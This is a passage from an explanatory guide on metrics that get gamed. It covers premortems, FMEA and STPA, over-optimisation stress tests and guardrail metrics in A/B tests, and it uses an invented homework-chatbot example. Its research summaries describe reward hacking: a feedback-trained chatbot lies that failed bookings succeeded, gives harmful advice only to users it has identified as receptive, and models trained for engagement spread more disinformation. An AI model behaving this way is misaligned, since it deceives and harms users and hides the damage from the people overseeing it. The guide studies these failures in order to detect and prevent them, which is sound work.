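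Premortems also make people less confident in a plan. In a 2010 study that Collins summarises, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, and the premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students evaluating a university's response to a security breach, compared with students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A further experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that colleagues who can't attend could send in their reasons in writing.

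Lower confidence is useful only if people act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to take action to improve their results. They were individuals forecasting their own performance, not product teams reviewing a design, so the findings may not apply to such teams. Still, the homework team might easily blame its feature's imagined failure on lazy students. A facilitator can guard against this by asking, for each reason the team gives, which of its decisions allowed that to happen.

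In a premortem for a metric, the leader should announce that the metric succeeded: "It's next June. Students send 100 messages a week, the company has given us an award, and exam results have gone down. What happened?" If the leader says only that the project failed, as in an ordinary premortem, most people will think of low usage, bugs and missed deadlines. The new prompt is the tenfold question with the outcome treated as certain, and people can write their answers in the same few quiet minutes.

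### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have more formal methods for finding problems in a design. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) examines whether two of these methods could help companies assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning.

*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (FMEA) starts with a list of everything a system is supposed to do. For each function, the team writes down how it could go wrong, what the effect would be, what would cause it and how anyone would notice. It then scores three things from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is, and how hard the failure is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely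 to be detected. Standard practice is the reverse, and it has to be, or the failures that everyone notices would come out on top.)

In an example from Thoughtworks, a system that reminds a user of a relative who has died scores 3 for severity, 2 for probability and 7 for detection, which multiply to 42. One that shows a car advertisement to someone who doesn't drive scores 2, 5 and 3, which multiply to 30. The reminder ranks higher even though it is the less common mistake, mostly because the company is less likely to find out about it.

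FMEA fits metrics awkwardly because it looks for functions that fail. If the function of the chatbot's feature is "show three questions that students tap", a teaser that every student taps is a complete success. The team therefore needs to write the function in terms of the goal, for example "help the student take the next step in understanding". It can then list "students tap, but learn nothing" as a failure and score it at, say, 7 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, since the dashboard would show a high tap rate. Multiplying these gives 336. An irrelevant suggestion, which is common but harmless and obvious, might score 2 × 8 × 2 = 32.

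These numbers look more precise than they are. If the team can't tell whether the likelihood is a 2 or an 8, the product could be anything from 112 to 448. One of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that nobody knows whether social risks are 10% or 90% likely. The ranking still helps somewhat, because even 112 is well above 32.

*System Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) suits a metric-driven feature better, because it can find harm that occurs when nothing in the system breaks. The team first lists the losses people want to avoid, such as students being unable to solve problems unaided. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on something and gets feedback about the result. Next, the team asks whether each control action could be unsafe if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or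 stops too soon. Finally, it works out what could lead to each unsafe action.

In the chatbot, the ranking system is a controller whose action is to show suggestions. If it fails to show one, a stuck student could give up. It would be unsafe to show one during a practice test or before the student has attempted the problem, or to keep showing them after the student has understood. To see why the ranking system might do any of these, the team looks at the feedback arrow, which carries only taps. A curious student and one who wants the answer without doing the work produce the same tap. A teacher learns what students understand from marked homework, but no arrow runs from the teacher to the chatbot. The diagram shows this flaw in the metric before anyone has thought of a particular harm.

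Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed each method for another ten. The practitioners liked the structure, which they felt their own work lacked. They worried that FMEA takes too little account of how people use a system, and that STPA is harder to learn and relies on simplified representations of social life. One product manager thought companies would have to hire an entirely new type of person to use either method. The paper acknowledges that these are first impressions. Nobody carried out a full analysis, so the study can't show whether either method finds harms that a simpler workshop would miss.

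A small team probably doesn't need the full procedure for a few buttons. But it can still ask how anyone would notice a failure, as in FMEA, and spend ten minutes drawing the feedback arrows used in STPA.

### Harms that nobody in the room has thought of

In all these exercises, participants can only list what they can imagine. Several practitioners in the study by Rismani and colleagues raised this problem. One said the biggest difficulty was who is in the room, and another said a team looking through an American lens would miss things elsewhere. A third wondered how to find the kinds of risk that one is unaware of. Silent writing and imagining a failure can bring out what people know and haven't mentioned, but neither gives them knowledge they lack.

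The usual reply is to invite different people, which is a good idea but takes work. A product manager in the same study explained that the people with the right expertise are generally not on the team, so someone has to find them, brief them and get them to help. Teams under pressure to launch will be tempted to skip this. For a school chatbot, though, consulting one teacher and two students would take an afternoon, and they know things about homework that the engineers don't.

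Another reply is to give the group a record of what has gone wrong elsewhere. *BLIP* (2024) is a catalogue of undesirable consequences of digital technologies, extracted from online articles. In a test of the catalogue, computer science researchers who were experts in social media, voice assistants or virtual reality first had up to 15 minutes to list undesirable consequences in their own field from memory, without preparation. They listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with the catalogue than from memory. A product team new to a subject may gain even more than these experts did. But a catalogue built from articles covers scandals better than gradual losses, such as students understanding fractions slightly less well, because the news seldom reports such losses.

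Language models can make suggestions about a particular feature. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues presented an early tool for this, Farsight, in 2024. As a developer wrote a prompt for an AI application, Farsight displayed news stories about related incidents. It also generated possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer, which the developer could edit. In a study with 42 people who build such prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. Like the BLIP study, this one measured which harms people could name and did not track which harms later happened. Models have since improved so much that the result is mainly of historical interest, and a team can now get a longer and better list from an ordinary chatbot.

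When a list has eighty plausible harms on it, somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention. Asking a model about the metric helps here, because the answers are much easier to check than answers to a question about "possible harms to society". A team can give the model the exact counting rule and the list of things the optimiser can change, and ask for the twenty ways to raise the count that take the least effort. The team can then check each answer fairly easily by working out whether the count would really go up and how much effort it would take.

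*That's important, but* (2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, all of whom had built systems as part of their research. They generally thought it was important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, partly because they had no process for it. If product teams are similar, spending an hour on an imperfect method is still better than doing nothing, though it would be a mistake to treat the resulting list as complete.

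### The homework team's session and its record

Suppose the fictional homework team meets once it has written its design for suggested questions. Its four members invite a customer support worker, a maths teacher and two sixteen-year-old students. The group spends an hour on an ordinary consequence scan, takes a break, then spends half an hour on the metric.

The team writes about thirty notes in the first hour. They put "weaker students get stuck less often" and "answers get shorter so that there is something left to ask" in the "act" pile. One of the students says that some teachers look at the chatbot's activity report and give credit for using it, so tapping through suggestions would be an easy way to look busy. Nobody on the team knew this, and they put it under "influence". They put "Exam boards change their rules on AI" under "monitor".

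Over the next half-hour, the product manager reads out the story about next June, people write for five minutes, and the group estimates how much work each way of raising the count would take. It then picks the five that would take the least work and asks how each would show up in the team's data. The engineer writes up the result on one page.

| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Feature | Up to three suggested questions after each answer |
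| Goal | Students understand the material |
| Metric | Messages per student per week, currently 10; a tapped suggestion counts |
| What will push it | A quarterly target and A/B tests at first; perhaps a recommender system later |
| What the metric omits | Understanding of unfamiliar problems, time spent working unaided, whether students think of their own questions, teachers' trust |
| Changes agreed | Log tapped and typed messages separately; add a two-question quiz at the end of each topic; leave tapped messages out of the teachers' activity report |
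| Reopen this record if | The counting rule changes, a recommender system starts choosing the suggestions, or the count passes 16 |

| Cheapest ways to raise the count | Effort | Warning sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each answer in small pieces | One line in the model's instructions | Messages per problem go above 4 (now 2.5) | Engineer |
| Write suggestions as teasers | An afternoon | Many taps, but few students type anything afterwards | Designer |
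| Let taps replace students' own questions | None | Typed messages fall below 8 a week (now 10) | Data analyst |
| Let students tap for credit from teachers | None | Runs of taps less than two seconds apart | Customer support worker |
| Send reminders in the evening | One day | More messages after 10 p.m., with no rise in quiz scores | Product manager |

The numbers are guesses, and the team may have to change them once it has data. They are still worth writing down before anyone has a rising total to defend. The threshold of 4 messages per problem comes from the same arithmetic as before. At four problems a week, it equals 16 messages a week, the point at which the team has said it will look again.

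Each warning sign has one owner, who must check it and tell the others. The owner doesn't have to be the person who could cause the problem, and sometimes it is better if they aren't. For example, the product manager has promised a higher count, so the team might give the row about evening reminders to the analyst.

Several of the signs also depend on data the chatbot doesn't yet collect, so during the build the engineer has to log tapped and typed messages separately and record the time of each tap.

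## Optimising the metric on purpose before release

People in a workshop can list easy ways to raise a metric. Once part of the feature works, the team can also use software to search for them. In an offline stress test, the team optimises the metric much harder than the product ever will, with no live users, and checks what happens to the outcome the team cares about.

The test needs two scores. One is the metric, or a model that predicts it. The other is a separate measure that the team trusts more but can't use routinely, such as ratings by teachers. The team optimises the metric in stages, from no optimisation to extreme optimisation, and at each stage applies the trusted measure to a sample of the outputs. Usually both scores rise at first. If the trusted score then falls while the metric keeps rising, the team has found roughly how far it can optimise the metric before the outputs get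 worse. The trusted score must stay out of the optimisation, or it will become a second target.

Someone should also read the outputs from the most extreme optimisation, because they can reveal failures that a planning meeting would probably not predict. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally optimised a GPT model too hard for a positive-sentiment score. The model then steered its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

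### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-n selection. For each prompt, the model writes n responses and the team keeps the one that scores highest on the metric. This requires no training, and the team can increase the pressure by raising n.

Researchers measure the pressure by how far selection shifts the outputs away from what the model would normally write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one concentrates on outputs that are rare in the other. For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula:

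KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's possible responses that score lower than a given one, so that u = 0.99 at the 99th percentile. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n responses could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density among winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no two responses tie.

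The KL divergence is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1000. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.7, so increasing the pressure soon requires a much larger n. The formula also roughly estimates the pressure in a product. Picking the best of forty designs corresponds to 2.7, and a recommender picking from a million questions to 12.8. A test at n = 16 is therefore poor evidence about the recommender.

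Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when a metric picks the best of 64 responses, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A metric can rank ordinary responses well and still fail within that top 1%. In one of their synthetic cases, selecting hard on a metric with a ranking accuracy of 0.83 still made the results worse.

### The first over-optimisation curves

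Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton developed this kind of test at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every level of optimisation pressure would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

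The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting the gold score as zero before any optimisation, the researchers fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model, so they have to be estimated from data.

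For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150, but losing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 16, or n of about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore practical for finding the peak but not for measuring how far the gold score can fall after it.

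Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the data afterwards. They also found that small reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, a useful warning for a team that plans to train its own predictor.

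Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. The curves looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the small model's score. This graph is also easier for a product team to use, with the metric on the horizontal axis and the trusted score on the vertical axis.

### What has changed since 2022

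*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Its trusted measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible results besides a rise and fall: quality can keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A team that stops at n = 4 may not be able to tell which result it has.

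Gui and colleagues measured how often selection fails on public data, using 13 reward models and five types of task with checkable answers. Each prompt had 32 responses. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The other six combinations all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any selection made the code worse, by as much as 17 points at n = 32.

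They then used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using n = 32. Their new statistic detected the problem very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, which is how often a metric prefers the better of two responses. A team can start by checking that. The results apply only up to n = 32, so a metric that holds up there can still fail at n = 1000.

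*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the familiar rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and avoided the fall with a more pessimistic selection rule. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on the same set, up to n = 256, and found no clear fall. The outcome evidently depends on the model and metric, so a team can't take a safe limit from someone else's paper.

### Training a throwaway model

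Training can apply much more optimisation pressure than best-of-n, and it is the more relevant test if the team plans to use the metric as a reward signal. The team trains a copy of its model to raise the metric, checks the copy at intervals with the trusted measure, and deletes it afterwards.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to answer legal questions. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90% to 11%. The length limit may have cut off the answers, since the reward favoured responses longer than the limit allowed and the answer was supposed to come last. This was a single run, and a higher limit might have changed the result.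 It took only about four hours on one graphics processor, so trying something similar should not require much compute.

Sahoo and Shenk also tested ways of detecting the problem during training, including the rolling correlation between the metric and the trusted score over recent responses. It should be near 1 for a healthy metric and drift towards 0 as the metric stops tracking the trusted score. In their run it hovered around 0 and ended at −0.02. That is a weak test of the method, because the reward never depended on correctness and so there was no strong correlation to begin with. A low correlation can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that it can fall towards zero among top-scoring designs while performance on the goal keeps improving, so the team should plot the average trusted score alongside it.

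Another diagnostic, the Regret Gap, estimates how much of the metric's rise has no matching gain in the trusted score:

Regret Gap = rise in metric − α × rise in trusted score

Here, α is how much the metric rose for each point of trusted score gained early in training, which differs from the α in the curves above. Suppose messages at first rose by 0.5 for each extra quiz point. If messages later rise by 6 and quiz scores by 2 points, the gap is 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 messages.

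Sahoo and Shenk estimated α from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two scores moved together during that time. In their run, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% within that tenth, so the assumption was doubtful. Estimating α from ordinary data before training starts would be safer.

They had also designed a score to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly. It depended mostly on length, which the reward also encouraged, so it rose to nearly its maximum and no longer distinguished good responses from bad. The same could happen to any trusted measure that depends on some of the same features as the metric.

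### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Thumbs-up ratings are a tempting reward signal because they are free to collect and seem to measure whether users are happy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from them. They generated 128,000 opening situations in which users discussed a personal problem, tried to book something with a tool that failed, asked whether to do something harmful, or asked about politics. Language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on its ratings and repeated the process.

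The chatbot started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it began encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them, and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In a further test, only 2% of the users with personal problems would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave the harmful advice only to them. An average across all users would hardly change. A reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. With 300 conversations, the chance would be well below 1%.

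The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into the training, but this did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It improved the chatbot's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to please users at the expense of truth or their interests), which made the problem harder to notice. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying about the bookings.

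No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour would be in a real product. It does show that public benchmarks are a poor choice of trusted measure. A team should instead check responses to the kinds of prompts it used in training, with the users' backgrounds included.

### Models trained for sales, votes and engagement

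In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested metrics closer to those a business might use. They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for harmful content.

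The clearest result came from Qwen's social media posts, using the second version. The simulated audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The paper's summary reports this as a 188.6% increase, which is accurate but makes a fairly rare problem sound common. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

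The evidence on sales is weaker. With the second version of the training, misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Repeated checks of the untrained model varied more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts rather than by biographies. Populist campaign language and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. Teams running this kind of test should use at least two audiences and report the number of harmful outputs as well as the percentage change.

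Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. The simulation therefore predicted the rise in the metric well in this case. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so their choices can't show whether the misleading claims would have harmed them.

### Stored logs and simulated users for recommender systems

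A team with a recommender system can often start with its stored data. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under the old ranking rule to estimate how a new one would perform. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a step before live testing. A common method weights each record by the new rule's probability of making that choice, divided by the old rule's probability of making it. If the old rule showed a question 10% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each tap on that question counts five times.

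This works best when the two rules are similar, but a heavily optimised rule tends to pick items that the old one hardly ever showed. If the new rule always shows a question that the old one showed one time in a thousand, each logged tap counts a thousand times, and a handful of students can decide the result. If the old rule never showed the question, the log has no data on it. The team can reduce this problem by showing some items at random while it collects the log. The log also needs to include the trusted measure, because taps alone can't show whether students learned anything.

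The alternative is to simulate users, who can react to items that have never appeared before. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) explains that simulations can explore long-term effects that short live experiments miss, but depend on assumptions about how people behave.

*UserArena* (2026) checked eight simulators against a real A/B test of two ranking rules on a shopping service. The most accurate simulator predicted a difference in click rate that was 71% of the real one, and the others' predictions ranged from 0.4% to 215%. All eight predicted the right direction, but one A/B test isn't enough to show that they usually would. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) is more encouraging. Its simulator's results correlated strongly with those of real A/B tests, and settings tuned in the simulator improved the live product's metrics.

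Both checks are about predicting the metric, so they offer some support for using a simulator to estimate clicks, but not to judge whether those clicks do people any good. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which presents another simulator, recommends using it as a diagnostic tool and not as the only basis for a release decision.

### How the test can mislead

Simulated users are easier to please than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through the same customer-service tasks as 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, showed less frustration and gave higher ratings. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic simulators.

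*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator received the start of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message. It very closely matched customers who later paid. Customers who did not pay showed resistance in 25% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly made the simulated buyers less keen.

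These errors affect the two scores differently. Simulated users put up with pushy tactics, so the test can exaggerate how far such tactics would raise a metric, whereas a real student who got half an answer might close the app. Simulated users also complain too little, so their ratings can hide harm. It therefore makes sense to use simulated users to search for tactics and real people to judge the results. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) adds that a system trained against a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. Using more than one kind of simulator helps. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large gaps in all 24 simulators it tested and began to narrow them by combining complementary pairs.

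The trusted measure is also a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their test can't detect cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Similarly, teachers could give a high rating to an explanation that doesn't help students learn. A team can also fail to measure what goes wrong, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

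A breaking point found this way holds only for the model, metric and level of optimisation pressure the team tested. If any of these changes, the team has to repeat the test.

### The homework team's stress test

No student has used the suggestions yet, so the team in the invented homework example trains a small model on stored conversations to predict how many messages a student will send about a problem after a given reply. The team then has the chatbot write 256 replies to each of 200 stored homework questions, including suggested questions in each reply. For each homework question, the team finds the reply with the highest predicted message count among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 replies, choosing one for each group size.

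That gives 1,000 winning replies. Two maths teachers split them and rate each from 0 to 10 for how well it helps the student take the next step, without knowing which value of n it came from. At two minutes per reply, this takes each teacher about two days and probably costs more than the computing. The results below are invented.

| n | KL divergence | Predicted messages per student per week | Teachers' average rating |
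|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 5.2 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.14. The difference between n = 4 and n = 16 could easily be chance, but the fall to 5.2 is unlikely to be. Replies seem to get worse somewhere above 13 messages a week. The team had planned in its written record to look again at 16 messages a week, so it lowers that threshold to 14 and the matching limit on messages per problem from 4 to 3.5.

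The team then reads the 200 winners at n = 256. In 70 of them, the answer stops one step short, which was already on the list of easy ways to raise the count. Another 45 ask the student to confirm each line before the chatbot continues, a tactic nobody had thought of. One of the existing warning signs, a fall in typed messages, would not detect this tactic because students would keep typing "yes". The team adds the tactic to the record, with the share of typed messages under three words as the warning sign and the data analyst as its owner.

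The team decides it can still use message counts to compare hand-written versions of the feature, but it won't train the chatbot on them. If it later builds a recommender with a million questions, it can run the ranking rule over the whole pool and ask the teachers to rate the top-ranked questions. The stored conversations contain no suggestions, so the predicted counts could still be wrong, and the team will need to compare them with what students do in the A/B test.

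## Guardrail metrics, shipping rules and long-run effects in live experiments

An A/B test assigns users to the old or new version at random, so if the two groups end up clearly different, the feature is almost certainly the cause. The test can therefore catch a Goodhart failure if the team measures something close to its goal as well as the metric it hopes to raise. If the team measures only that metric, a harmful feature will look like a success, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did. An accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed how large the effect can be.

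### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more useful by comparison. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise these numbers. The bug looked like a success by either measure, but people would presumably have moved to another search engine if Bing had kept it.

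To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Sessions per user should rise when satisfied people come back, and Bing made this metric a key part of how it judges experiments. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't show a feature's effect in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean people are struggling and a fall may mean they have given up. For example, if people normally have 4 sessions with 2 queries each, a bug that pushes them to 2.2 queries per session raises total queries by 10% without adding a session.

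Sessions per user suits a search engine because users can easily go elsewhere. It would be a weaker choice for the invented homework chatbot, since students will keep coming back as long as their teachers set homework. The metric is also hard to measure precisely. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, note that detecting a given percentage change in it takes more users than for many other metrics, and that running the experiment longer doesn't help much.

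### The overall evaluation criterion

An *overall evaluation criterion* is the single measure a company uses to judge an experiment, often a weighted combination of metrics. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend one that responds within about two weeks and predicts long-term success. Profit is a poor choice, because a company can increase it temporarily by raising prices.

Amazon's marketing emails are a good example of how to build one. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, explain that Amazon first judged its automated email campaigns by the revenue from people who clicked through. Sending more emails could only increase that number, so customers got too many. Amazon then began to subtract the cost of losing subscribers:

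criterion = (revenue − unsubscribes × lifetime cost of an unsubscribe) ÷ number of users

The lifetime cost is the revenue Amazon expects to lose because it can no longer email that person. Suppose a campaign goes to 100,000 people, brings in $4,000 and causes 1,500 of them to unsubscribe. Counting only revenue, it earns 4 cents per person. If each unsubscribe costs $3, the total cost is $4,500 and the campaign loses half a cent per person. When Amazon applied the formula with a cost of only a few dollars per unsubscribe, more than half of its campaigns had a negative value. Amazon also changed its unsubscribe page to stop one type of email by default rather than all of them.

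The formula is a big improvement, but it leaves out people who find the emails annoying but never unsubscribe. It also measures the cost to Amazon, which may differ from the harm to the customer. Like any weighted sum, it allows a large enough gain to offset any amount of harm. That may be acceptable for unwanted emails, but a school would not want a chatbot to reduce students' understanding, however much it increased the number of messages.

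### Guardrails and non-inferiority

Guardrail metrics rule out such trades, because no gain in the main metric can make up for violating a guardrail. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a Bing team that wanted to add extra links to ads, and had to raise revenue without harming its main measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but made those measures worse and slowed the page, probably because they took up more space. The team then showed fewer ads per page to make room, and revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measurable harm to users. Without the guardrail, the team would probably have shipped the worse version.

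Teams often check a guardrail metric by testing whether it has got significantly worse, meaning by more than chance can easily explain. This is a weak check because a small experiment has such wide margins of error that it will rarely detect a loss, so nearly every feature passes.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the feature. Before the experiment, the team decides the largest loss it could accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The feature passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. In practice, the team looks at the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With a margin of 1 percentage point, three experiments might turn out as follows:

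| Estimated change in the guardrail | 95% interval | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 points | −2.8 to +1.2 | No | No |
| +0.1 points | −0.5 to +0.7 | No | Yes |
| −0.5 points | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

The experiment in the top row was too small to show much. A team that only looked for a significant loss would ship the feature, even though the loss might be almost 3 points. In the bottom row, the feature certainly does some harm, but less than the team said it would accept.

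### Spotify's shipping rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify's experimentation platform uses to recommend whether to ship a change. It recommends shipping only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
- no success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse;
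- no quality check finds a fault in the experiment itself.

In one of their examples, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. The team uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, in case the extra music only replaces podcasts, and also monitors the share of users whose app crashes. The rule requires guardrails to pass both kinds of test, so it would reject the feature in the bottom row of the table above. Schultzberg and colleagues include both tests partly because teams choose their own margins and may make them too generous.

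The quality checks matter because even a small imbalance between groups can be a sign of a fault that produces false results. *A/B Tests* (Kohavi, 2023) describes an experiment that should have split users equally but had about 820,000 in one group and 815,000 in the other. A difference this large would happen by chance only about once in 500,000 experiments, so something had gone wrong with the assignment or the data. In another experiment with a similar imbalance, several key metrics showed extremely strong effects. The cause was a bot, and no significant effects remained once the analysts removed it. About 6% of Microsoft's experiments have such an imbalance.

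Adding guardrails doesn't make a company more likely to ship a feature that breaks one of them. If the test uses the usual 5% threshold, such a feature has at most a 5% chance of passing the guardrail it breaks, and further guardrails only give it more chances to fail. Extra success metrics raise the risk of shipping a useless feature, because the feature needs to improve only one. With five independent success metrics, a useless feature has about a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Spotify's rule therefore divides the 5% threshold by the number of success metrics but doesn't change the threshold for guardrails.

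Adding guardrails makes good features more likely to fail. A test's *power* is its chance of giving the right answer when the feature has the effect the team planned for. For a guardrail, that is the chance of passing a feature that doesn't change the guardrail metric. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless feature passes all of them with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To keep the overall chance at 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 20% risk of a wrong rejection equally among the guardrails and the success test. With G guardrails, each test then needs a power of 1 − 0.2/(G + 1).

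| Guardrails | Harmless feature passes all, at 80% power each | Power each test needs | Users needed, relative to one test at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 51% | 95% | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 2.3 times |

The last column applies to a guardrail at the 5% threshold. The full rule needs slightly more users because the other checks can also reject a good feature by chance.

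Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a feature that improved five success metrics and left five guardrails unchanged. When the metrics were independent, the full rule approved the feature only 26% of the time without the correction and 86% of the time with it. Even when the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the uncorrected rule approved it 62% of the time.

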